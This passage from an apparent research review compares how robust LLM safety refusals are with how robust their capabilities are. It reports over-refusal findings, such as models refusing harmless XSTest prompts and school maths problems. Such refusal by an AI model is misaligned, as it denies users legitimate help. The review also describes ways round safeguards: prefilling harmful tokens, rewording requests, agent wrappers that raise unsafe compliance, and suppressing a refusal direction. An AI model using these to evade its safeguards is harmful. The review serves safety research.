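*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) tested longer attempts at persuasion and found a counterexample. Nine models answered multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety, then faced three rounds of argument for a wrong option. GPT-4o resisted persuasion better on the safety questions than on the knowledge questions, where it abandoned 51% of its correct answers and its accuracy fell from 56% to 27%. Llama-3.1-8B yielded almost completely on both, ending with an accuracy of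 1.3% on knowledge and 4.2% on safety.

This test may partly measure knowledge of what is safe, because choosing the safe option in a quiz differs from refusing a harmful request. It does show that safety answers are not always the easier ones to shift. Tan and colleagues then trained the Llama model on examples of both resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones. Its accuracy on safety questions after misleading persuasion rose to 77%, so its earlier weakness was not a fixed limit.

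### Noise from batching

If safety replies varied more than factual answers even when the same prompt was run twice, part of any difference between them under rewording would be noise. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) studied batching, one source of noise that remains at a temperature of zero.

In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results. Much of this difference came from scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 replies that the scoring program had marked as changed, and only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. Most of the others were refusals worded differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, close to the original capability rate, although the paper gives no corrected rate for capability alone.

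The difference also disappeared in a larger set of 15 models, where safety results changed 0.94 times as often as capability results. Between 0% and 2.4% of safety results changed, depending on the model. The share was highest in models whose text changed most often in general (a correlation of 0.91), and the type of safety training made no detectable difference. There were 159 changes towards refusal and 81 towards compliance. An apparent weakness in safety can thus come from a few small models and an imperfect scoring program.

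Software can remove this kind of noise. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed in the first experiment. With the usual software, 22 changed again, and with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch, none did. Researchers who run open models themselves could use such a setting when they test rewording, so they would have fewer changes to explain. The rates of change from batching are also far below the 5% to 13% of harmful requests that became unsafe after rewording in Zhou and colleagues' study, so batching alone is unlikely to explain those failures.

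### Scientific agents

A model's instructions and tools can also change both its safety and its capability. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested GPT models inside five software wrappers that turn a model into an agent for scientific research. A wrapper supplies instructions, background information and tools without changing the model itself. The table shows GPT-5.2's results on 50 GPQA questions and 50 harmful chemistry requests, each run three times in its original wording.

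| Wrapper | GPQA accuracy | Average unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 1.3% |
| ChemToolAgent | 68% | 15.3% |
| Biomni | 70% | 16.0% |
| STELLA | 76% | 0.7% |
| DrugAgent | 28% | 50.0% |

Changes in safety and accuracy were not consistently related. Two wrappers made GPT-5.2 much less safe but changed its accuracy by only three or four questions out of 50, which could be chance. STELLA seemed to improve accuracy without affecting safety, and DrugAgent reduced both.

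DrugAgent also lowered accuracy and raised unsafe compliance in the other two models with complete results. On the log-odds scale, safety fell more than accuracy for GPT-5.2 (4.3 against 1.4) and GPT-5.5 (3.0 against 0.7), but slightly less for GPT-5.6-Luna (1.0 against 1.3). The safety figure for GPT-5.2 is especially uncertain because its baseline is only 2 unsafe replies in 150.

Lee and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the share of requests that received at least one unsafe reply in three attempts. This share was 72% for GPT-5.2 with DrugAgent, compared with an average unsafe compliance of 50%. The choice of measure can reverse a result. In a test with reworded requests, STELLA lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's average unsafe compliance from 26.7% to 22.7%, but raised the share with at least one unsafe reply from 36% to 40%.

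A chemistry request also tests capability, because a model that gets the chemistry wrong may give no usable help. GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of the harmful requests without a wrapper and only 9% with the DrugAgent wrapper, yet its average unsafe compliance, as assessed by the judges, was under 3% in both cases. As with encoded requests, a low rate of unsafe compliance may reflect limited capability rather than stable safety behaviour.

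The wrappers change too much at once to show the effect of wording. In tests where an automated attacker revised its requests, Lee and colleagues turned off tools or memory in two of the wrappers. Unsafe compliance changed by at most 6 points and stayed far above the rate without a wrapper. Other parts of the wrappers, such as the instructions, may therefore matter more, but the experiment could not separate their effects.

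### How close each test comes to a fair comparison

None of the seven studies meets all six requirements for a fair comparison. The most common problem is that the disturbance or the scoring differs between the safety and capability items. Even where the disturbance is the same, it is usually not a rewording that preserves meaning.

| Study | Design | Disturbance | Gap | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
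| *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* | Seven models, groups of variants | Jailbreak templates for safety, ordinary formats for mathematics | GPT-5.2's group accuracy was 18% on safety and 81% on mathematics | Different disturbances and starting rates |
| Gringras | Five models, same questions in two formats | Removing the answer options | Scores moved 5 to 20 points on safety and 9 on MMLU | Different scoring for each format |
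| Choi and Kwon | 12 models, safety and commonsense questions | New facts that change the right answer | Models kept outdated answers 17.4 points more often on safety | Measures rigidity, not instability |
| Kim and Flanigan | Nine models, factual and moral questions | Claims of expert or majority support | Models gave way on about 37% of moral and 34% of factual questions | Moral accuracy at chance |
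| Tan and colleagues | Nine models, knowledge and safety questions | Three rounds of persuasion | GPT-4o resisted better on safety | Safety quiz rather than harmful requests |
| Kadadekar | 15 models in the larger test | Different batch conditions | Safety results changed 0.94 times as often as capability results | Measures noise, not the effect of wording |
| Lee and colleagues | Three models with complete results on both halves | Scientific agent software | No consistent relationship | Many changes at once, 50 items per test |

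## What safety training changes in a model's responses

Counting failures can show that a safety behaviour is fragile, but not why. One proposed explanation is shallow safety alignment, the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. The evidence comes from comparing models token by token before and after safety training. This evidence is about the model's output, so connecting it to the wording of the input requires a further argument.

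### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the safety-trained versions that their developers released. Before writing each token, a model gives a probability to every token that could come next. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

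D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_v P(v) ln(P(v) / Q(v)),

where P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token v, and Q(v) is the probability from the base model. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible openings, a refusal and an agreement. If the trained model refuses 90% of the time and the base model 10%, the divergence is 1.76. If they choose between two later words 50% and 45% of the time, it is only 0.005.

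The researchers paired each of 330 harmful requests with a harmful answer, then compared the trained and base models' next-token predictions at every position in the answer. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The trained models were much less likely than the base models to start a harmful answer, but partway through one they predicted the next token much as the base models did.

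Their refusals also began in nearly the same way every time. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same model 50 different harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with the same three words.

Such an opening alone makes even a model without safety training look much safer. With no opening supplied, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize", the rate fell to 14.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" it fell to 2.1%. The same openings reduced the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by refusing usually go on refusing. Safety training can therefore succeed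 on most tests by changing only how the reply starts.

The reverse also holds, though less completely. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful help when it wrote its own opening. When the reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful help 42% of the time, and with the first 40 tokens it did so 57% of the time.

### Training a model to recover

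Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at refusing after it has started to comply with a harmful request. People write example replies that refuse from the start. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded on replies it writes itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the missing practice by training it on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the target reply was a refusal. In the other half, it started with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers, to keep the rest of its behaviour the same. The table shows unsafe compliance on the 330 requests before and after this training.

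| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reply already contains 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply already contains 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request altered by an automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The training also substantially raised the KL divergence on later harmful tokens and barely affected the model's ordinary usefulness. Its win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5% on a test in which a judge compares its answers with another model's.

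The last row is the most relevant to wording because only that test changed the request. It shows the smallest improvement, but it is a poor guide to the effect of paraphrasing because the search was specifically for text that would make the model start its reply by agreeing.

A second experiment protected the opening of the response during later training. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its unsafe compliance from 1.5% to 23.4%. When the researchers limited how far the probabilities of the first five tokens could move, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarise almost as well. When the fine-tuning task was school mathematics, the same limit lowered accuracy by about 4 points. These results are good evidence that the opening has a causal role in safety, at least in models of this generation.

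### Why later tokens might learn less

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. It starts from autoregressive consistency, their term for a model's tendency to continue text in the direction it has already taken. In the strict form, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. This means that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest.

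The first proposition concerns how much a small change in the model's weights θ can alter its predictions at such a position. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token is almost certain, changing the scores slightly hardly moves the probabilities, for the same reason that the Rasch curve is flat near its ends. If the scores themselves change by at most C per unit change in the weights, then

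‖∇_θ p‖ < C√(2ε),

where ∇_θ p describes how the next-token probabilities respond to the weights.

The second proposition applies this limit to training. Supervised fine-tuning sums −ln p over the tokens of the example refusal, and the learning signal from each token is ∇_θ p divided by p. A late token therefore contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). If ε is small enough, most of the signal must come from the tokens before t_c, which start the refusal. A similar limit holds for DPO. A theorem extends the result from one training step to many, but the limit loosens with each step, so the theorem covers only a restricted amount of training.

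The strict assumption doesn't hold in practice. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to the actual next tokens of refusals and harmful answers. These rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The researchers argue that values of around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, but say their evidence supports only a "soft" version of the assumption. This weakens the result considerably, because the first limit rises from 0.14C when ε is 0.01 to C when ε is 0.5, which is no tighter than the bound they assumed. Refusals can also run to hundreds of tokens, so many small signals could add up to more than a few large ones. The argument gives a believable reason why a model would learn less from each later token, but doesn't prove that it learns little from them in total.

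If models continue in the direction the reply is already taking, a long refusal should not protect a model when harmful text appears later in the same reply. Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat three kinds of extra safety training and measuring how often it continued with more harmful text after 25 to 100 tokens of it.

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
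|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a harmful start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery from harmful text at varied points | 7–21% | 3–6% |

The first row is a control that Qi and colleagues' main comparison lacked. It shows that training on more refusals of the usual kind doesn't teach a model to recover. The second row shows that a model trained to recover at the start recovers less well elsewhere. What the model learned therefore depended on the situations that the training covered, so depth alone doesn't fully describe it.

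A rival explanation is that the training signal weakens over the course of the response. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that this happens because an early token affects every later prediction, while a late token affects only its own. Training would then be complete at the start of the response but incomplete later on. They report that the KL divergence between an aligned Llama model and its base model is about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones.

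Bach and colleagues try to locate the unfinished parts by looking for base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. These counts are hard to interpret because each model's probabilities sum to 1, so whenever two models differ, some tokens must be more probable under the base model. Most of the tokens they found were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count also fell by about a sixth between early and later positions in harmless contexts, which suggests that much of the pattern is unrelated to safety.

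The intervention by Bach and colleagues is more persuasive. While the model was writing, they penalised tokens in proportion to how much the base model favoured them. When a reply began with four harmful tokens, the rate at which the model continued it harmfully fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, while accuracy on MMLU fell by only 1.2 points. Moving a model further from its base throughout a reply can therefore make it safer, but this would be true whether the original training had stopped too early or had been too weak everywhere.

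### Other training changes the opening too

The concentration of changes in early tokens is a weakness specific to safety training only if other kinds of training don't share it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), published about six months before Qi and colleagues' paper, found something similar for post-training in general. It reports that base and aligned models rank the same token first at most positions, that the differences are mainly in style, such as linking words and safety disclaimers, and that they matter more for earlier tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes the same fading difference between base and instruction-following models, but finds that a reasoning model's distinctive tokens cluster at the beginnings of sentences throughout the response.

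The most detailed measurements come from mathematics, where *Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One training method left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged, and a more conservative one left more than 98% almost unchanged. The changes were largest at the start of the response, smaller in the middle and slightly larger again at the end. Training for a capability can therefore also affect few token positions and have its largest effects at the start of a response.

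Supervised fine-tuning changed more of the response. In the Qwen team's comparison, it raised the divergence throughout the response, though still most at the start. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which studied training on reasoning problems, found that the top choice after supervised fine-tuning was the same as the base model's at 78.9% of positions. At 5.5% of positions, the fine-tuned model made a choice that the base model was unlikely to make. Reinforcement learning changed far fewer positions.

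These results fit Lyu and colleagues' explanation better than Bach and colleagues'. If the signal weakened only because a token came late, it should decline as sharply in worked solutions as in refusals. If it weakens because the text becomes predictable, it should stay stronger in solutions, where later steps contain new information. Stock refusals are unusually predictable, so they may be shallow partly because their later tokens add little information.

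### Reasoning about safety before answering

Developers can also train a model to consider whether a request is harmful before it replies, as in deliberative alignment. In this method, a strong reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. Developers remove the policy from these examples, filter them and train another model on those that remain, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. They often add reinforcement learning afterwards.

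This changes more of the response. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, rewarded reasoning models separately for assessing the risk, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning and being useful. The KL divergence from the original model stayed high along the whole response on safety data and low on general data. Part of the low figure is by design, because the method removes any component of a safety update that would push against improvement in reasoning. If g_s is the direction of the safety update and g_r that of the reasoning update, and the two conflict, it replaces g_s with

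g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²) g_r,

which no longer opposes g_r.

A sustained divergence doesn't prove that a safety behaviour is deeper. A model that has learned to write a long assessment in a new style will differ from its original at almost every token, even if the assessment has no effect on the answer. Models can also give equally safe answers while differing widely in the quality of their safety reasoning. On one test of a 7-billion-parameter model, a standard reinforcement learning method and SAVeR² both produced safe responses about 99% of the time, but scored 27% and 78% respectively for the quality of their safety reasoning.

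In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a model's deliberation matters for safety. Their models assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The changes from training were spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision. After that, the trained and untrained models gradually converged. When the researchers removed the decision and kept the assessment, safety fell more than in any of their other variations. When they forced the decision to be a refusal, every reply was safe, even before training. This design moves the decisive point later, but everything after that point still depends on a short span of text.

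The training raised the average safety score of Llama-3.1-8B across five sets of multi-turn conversations from 60% to 90%. It also raised over-refusal from 10% to 20% on XSTest and from 30% to 54% on a second test. Over-refusal also rose in other safety-trained reasoning models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original. More deliberation had not made these models much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

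Reasoning doesn't make the decision stable either. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on the reasoning of larger ones and drew eight replies to each harmful prompt. For a significant share of the prompts on which a model had failed, more than half of its eight replies were safe. The model often reasoned about safety in the failed replies too. Such a model would have a high noise floor in a rewording study, because its replies vary even when the prompt stays the same.

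Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe replies to behaviour left over from before the training, because those replies diverged less from the original model. From each set of eight replies, they then chose the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This cut unsafe replies by 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by about 8% and 11%. Their interpretation is plausible but partly circular. If the original model tended to comply, any compliant reply will resemble what it would have written, whatever caused the failure.

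### The coverage argument

An older argument directly concerns the input, unlike the evidence so far. In 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails where it covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. Pretraining teaches a model to understand requests in a vast range of languages, styles and formats, while safety training uses mostly plainly worded ones. The model will therefore understand some inputs that are unlike any it has learned to refuse. Its capabilities carry over to those inputs, but its safety behaviours may not.

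*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from research on reasoning. It argues that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, so safety training makes existing refusal patterns more likely without removing the ability to produce harmful content. It infers that refusal is unlikely to extend beyond the kinds of input in the training data. That doesn't follow, since a model could learn to apply an existing refusal pattern to anything it recognises as harmful. The premise also comes from work on reasoning, so if it implies that trained refusals are fragile, it implies the same about trained reasoning skills.

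The coverage argument is more specific than the thin-layer view. It predicts that safety should hold up about as well as capability under ordinary English paraphrases, which both kinds of training cover, and worse in forms that the model understands but safety training seldom included. The rewording studies loosely fit this prediction. Zhou and colleagues found little change in average unsafe compliance under paraphrase, and the largest increases in small models came from unusual styles. Translation fits less well, since it made GPT-4o-mini less safe and Gemini 2.5 Pro safer.

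Developers can also change the coverage of safety training. In Xiao and colleagues' work, 50 safety examples in a matching style restored refusals in that style, where ordinary safety examples had failed. Lyu and colleagues' models learned to recover at the positions where they had practised. If a little more varied data removes the fragility, late learning would be a poor explanation for it.

### Does a shallow response mean sensitivity to wording?

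A safety behaviour can depend on only the first few words of a response and still be robust to rewording. For example, a model's first word might determine whether it refuses, but if the model chooses that word by reliably judging whether the request is harmful, it would treat every paraphrase the same way. Another model might reason about safety for three paragraphs, but only when a request contains certain alarming words. A plot of KL divergence by token position would show that training had changed its responses well beyond the first few words, but rewording a harmful request to avoid the alarming words could still bypass the safety behaviour.

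The argument that shallow safety training makes refusals sensitive to wording relies on a step that often goes unstated. It assumes that a refusal depends on one early decision, so a small disturbance can reverse the whole reply, while a worked answer depends on many steps and can recover from a mistake.

The first half of the claim has good support. Starting base models' replies with a refusal made them far safer, while starting safety-trained models' replies with a few harmful tokens often made them unsafe. In Ma and colleagues' models, the written decision controlled the reply. The evidence is strongest for older models that open their refusals with stock phrases. Newer models vary their refusals more and often avoid harm without refusing, so their first words probably have less effect on the rest of the reply.

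The second half is weaker. The Qwen team in effect tested it by replacing some of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices at the positions where the two disagreed most, and the worked answers did not generally recover. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised accuracy from 8% to about 25%. Replacing around 29 tokens per response, 5% of the total, removed the whole gain. Most of the replacements looked reasonable to a reader, but even the first few lowered accuracy noticeably. A stronger model, which scored 45%, lost its gain after about 173 replacements.

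The effects still differed in degree. Accuracy fell gradually as the replacements accumulated, whereas five tokens were enough to turn many refusals into harmful replies. But the tests also differed in what they inserted. The refusal test used openly harmful text, while the accuracy test used plausible alternatives on problems that the model usually got wrong anyway.

A long answer is more robust than a short decision only when the model very often recovers from slips or very rarely makes them. Suppose each step of a 20-step solution has a 2% chance of a slip. If the model never recovers, it reaches the right answer only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), compared with 98% for a single decision with the same 2% risk. If it corrects four slips in five, it reaches the right answer 92% of the time (0.996²⁰), which is still slightly below the single decision's 98%.

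Many capability tests don't require a worked answer. A model that picks one of four options makes a single early decision, as it does when it chooses whether to refuse. In Alkaeed and colleagues' study of multiple-choice medical questions, one rewording changed 7% to 17% of the answers. If dependence on a single decision makes behaviour sensitive to wording, multiple-choice answers should be as sensitive as refusals. A fair test would compare refusals with short answers and see whether worked answers are steadier than both.

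Two sets of results come closer to linking the depth of safety training with sensitivity to rewording. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat their varied recovery training, then tested it on 200 harmful requests rewritten by an automated attacker. Unsafe compliance was 1.0%, down from 7.5% in the original model. With a second attacker of the same general kind, it fell from 5.5% to 1.0%. Training the model's output therefore made it more robust to changes in the input. However, the study did not include a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, so any extra safety training might have worked as well.

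The other results come from Sun and colleagues, who tested 7-billion-parameter reasoning models on harmful requests in their original form and in two rewritten forms designed to get around safeguards.

| Training | Original | First rewriting | Second rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.7% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| PPO | 98.4% | 97.1% | 97.8% |
| GRPO | 92.0% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

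The figures are the percentage of requests handled safely. The first three rows are standard methods that train on preferences or a single overall reward, and none lost more than 2 points when the requests changed. If training without the detailed safety rewards left a model dependent on wording, we would expect a larger fall. But these are only averages, and the standard models also reason before they answer, so they may not be shallow in the original sense.

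Ulurmak and Kurban classify accounts in which safety training changes what a model does more than what it represents as hypotheses about particular models and interventions. The idea that shallow changes to a model's output make it more sensitive to the wording of its input should also be treated as a hypothesis. Testing it would mean safety-training copies of one model to different depths on the same set of requests, then comparing how often ordinary paraphrases change their refusals and their short factual answers. If the shallow copies changed their refusals more often while their factual answers stayed equally steady, depth would affect how sensitive refusals are to wording. If not, the cause would have to lie in how the model reads the request before it writes anything.

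## What the network responds to when it refuses

A model processes the whole request before it starts to reply, so whether it refuses could depend on what the request asks for or on which words it contains. The two usually go together, because people who ask for harmful things tend to use alarming words. Researchers have tried to separate them by changing one word at a time and by examining the network's internal activity.

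### Adding or replacing one word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families. They took 130 harmful requests that all eight models answered at least some of the time, and added one unrelated harm-related word to each. Placing the word at the end raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the effect was smallest in the smallest model and largest in the largest.

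A model may take a stray word as part of the request, so adding one doesn't count as a rewording that preserves meaning. In one study that added such words to harmless requests, a Qwen model treated the added word as something the user had asked about in 98.6% of its refusals. In a separate chat, the same model could usually pick out the word that didn't belong, but its refusal rate still rose by 33 points on the requests where it could do so.

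A second test comes closer to ordinary rewording. The researchers took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced the word that seemed to contribute most to the refusal with a harmless synonym. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that seemed to contribute nothing changed refusal by at most 2 points, so neither editing in general nor random variation explains the fall.

However, some of the synonyms may have changed the meaning of the requests. One outside judge model accepted 61% of the reworded requests as equivalent to the originals, and another accepted 79%. Among the pairs that both accepted, refusal fell by only 2 to 16 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of wording. That range comes from replacing influential words in requests that the models had already refused, so replacing a random word in a random request would usually reduce refusal by less.

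On harmful requests, replacing the most influential word lowered the refusal rate by 8 to 23 points, or by 1 to 10 points among pairs that both judges accepted. The rate of harmful replies rose by at most 4 points. As in the study by Zhou and colleagues, replies that were not refusals often gave no harmful help. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, the model that proposed synonyms could not find one that kept the meaning without a harmful association, so vocabulary and meaning are hard to separate in these cases.

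### A direction shared by many words

To find out what harm-related words do inside a model, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 requests with 24 pairs of words. Each pair consisted of a harm-related word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, just before the reply began. For request p and word pair w, the shift is

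D_pw = h_pw(harm) − h_pw(neutral),

where h is the internal state after the model has read the request with that word added. The subtraction removes whatever the two versions share, including the effect of adding any word at all. The shift can then be split into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw.

Here μ is the average shift over all requests and words, A_p is the part specific to the request, B_w is the part specific to the word, and I_pw is the part specific to their combination. In the Qwen model that the researchers studied most closely, different harm-related words moved the internal state largely in the same direction. μ accounted for 30% of the squared size of the shifts and B_w for 15%. If words such as "bomb" and "illegal" had moved the state in unrelated ways, B_w would have been large and μ small.

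The size of a shift along this direction also predicted how much refusal would change, even for requests and words not used to calculate the direction (a rank correlation of 0.65). In all eight models, moving the internal state along the model's own version of the direction raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Moving it by the same amount in random directions had almost no effect.

The models responded to words in context, although a single word could still have more influence than it should. The direction separated harmless from harmful XSTest requests that share the word "kill" with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.998, where 1 is perfect. A word's average effect across many requests was a poor predictor of how much replacing it would change refusal in a particular request. The shift that the replacement caused in that request was a better predictor.

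### How harmless content becomes tied to refusal

Zhang and colleagues did not track the direction during training, so their study cannot show that safety training creates it. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* offers an account of how such associations could form. A user in a training example might ask for help creating a video of actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is the reason to refuse, but the request also contains harmless parts, such as creating a video and asking for help. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, without marking which part is the reason for it. The paper calls the harmless parts refusal triggers.

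The researchers tested this by removing the harmful content from the training requests. A Llama 3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of the harmless remainders. After fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4%. They then rewrote the remainders at the three levels described earlier.

| Harmless request | Refused after safety training |
|---|---|
| Original remainder | 71.4% |
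| Paraphrase that keeps every entity, event and action | 70.6% |
| Version that may drop one of them | 64.3% |
| Version that may drop any number | 45.4% |

Paraphrasing requests made almost no difference on average, while changing their content made a large difference. The model had learned to refuse too broadly, but its refusals depended more on the subject of a request than on its exact wording. Because these are averages, the results for individual requests could still have changed in both directions.

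The researchers next replaced the ordinary instructions in the training data with 248 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. The table shows the results for the same model, with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Koala contains ordinary requests to chatbots, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look risky.

| Training | Koala refused | OR-Bench refused | GSM8K refused | SORRY-Bench not refused |
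|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary instructions | 57.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning, matched requests | 21.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary instructions | 6.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched requests | 4.4% | 57.1% | 0.0% | 25.3% |

Compared with about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the matched requests greatly reduced over-refusal. They also made the model less safe, particularly with reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful requests it did not refuse tripled. This may be because the harmless cues had also been helping the model refuse harmful requests. The study detected refusals by keywords, so some replies in the last column may not have given harmful help.

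The GSM8K column shows how safety training can distort a capability score. One version of the model refused 96% of school mathematics problems. A test that recorded only accuracy would have suggested an almost complete loss of mathematical ability, although the model might have solved many of the problems if it had answered them.

### Stock replies and single words

The wording of the training replies also affects what a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied on two tests of harmless requests that look risky (XSTest and OKTest) and two tests of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct).

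| Replies to harmful requests in training | Complied, harmless | Complied, harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% / 41% | 2% / 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% / 44% | 3% / 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% / 46% | 2% / 4% |
| Varied refusals, then a reason | 55% / 55% | 2% / 2% |
| Reason only | 71% / 60% | 2% / 6% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 80% / 72% | 4% / 5% |

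The polite opening caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock refusal, even though it contains no refusal, so the repetition itself seems to cause much of the problem. If every reply to a harmful request starts with the same words, a model can learn to produce them from any feature that those requests share. A model that has to explain why counterfeiting is illegal must use information about the particular request. Inspection of the trained models is consistent with this. The words that most influenced the start of the reply were usually risky or uninformative when training included the stock refusal, but nearly always carried the meaning of the request when training used reasons alone.

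Another experiment tied the stock refusal to a single word. The researchers chose five words, including "money" and "steal", and trained one model for each. The stock refusal appeared only in the training replies to the 51 or so requests containing that model's word. Each model then complied less often with harmless questions containing its own word than the other four models did. The differences were small, from about 6 to 17 points, or roughly three to eight of the 50 questions for each word, but they suggest that a few dozen examples can link a word to refusal.

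Leaving out the stock refusal had little effect on other results. Llama's average score on six capability tests was 53.3% with reasons alone and 54.1% with both reasons and the stock refusal, and Mistral's was slightly higher with reasons alone. Unsafe compliance on four sets of harder harmful prompts was about the same either way. Over-refusal caused by risky-looking words therefore depends partly on how developers write the training data, and is not an unavoidable result of teaching safety late. None of these experiments measured how often paraphrasing a request changed the outcome.

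### Where refusal sits in the network

A small disturbance might be enough to change refusal if refusal depended on one small part of a network, and early evidence seemed to suggest that it did. Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal depended on a single direction, the refusal direction introduced earlier. Suppressing it made chat models much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

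Later work found differences between kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds concerned safety, while others concerned vague questions or tasks the model could not do. Pairs of directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, and a few pairs were almost unrelated. When the researchers suppressed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

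Strengthening any of the directions, however, made a model refuse more requests of every kind, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by all kinds of refusal, plus others specific to particular styles or subjects. The main results use settings at which the models refused almost every request, harmful or not, so differences in how much each direction increased refusal would have been hard to detect.

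A third approach is to study a network's weights instead of its activity. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) compared two safety-trained models with matching models that lacked the same safety training. They copied some of the safety-trained weights into each matching model and counted the resulting refusals. Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately. Copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. In one pair, the matching model refused 19 of 30 harmful requests with the copied MLP weights and 5 with the copied attention weights.

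In all six searches for the most important group of MLP layers, layers 8 to 11, out of 28 or 32, were chosen first. But in five of the six searches, copying more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusal, so the layers' effects did not simply add up. The evidence is limited, since the main tests used at most 30 requests each. The researchers also checked the patterns on a larger set with 100 harmful requests, but in both cases the only harmful requests included were ones that the safety-trained model refused and the other model did not. MLP layers also contain several times as many weights as attention layers in these models, so copying them changes more of the network.

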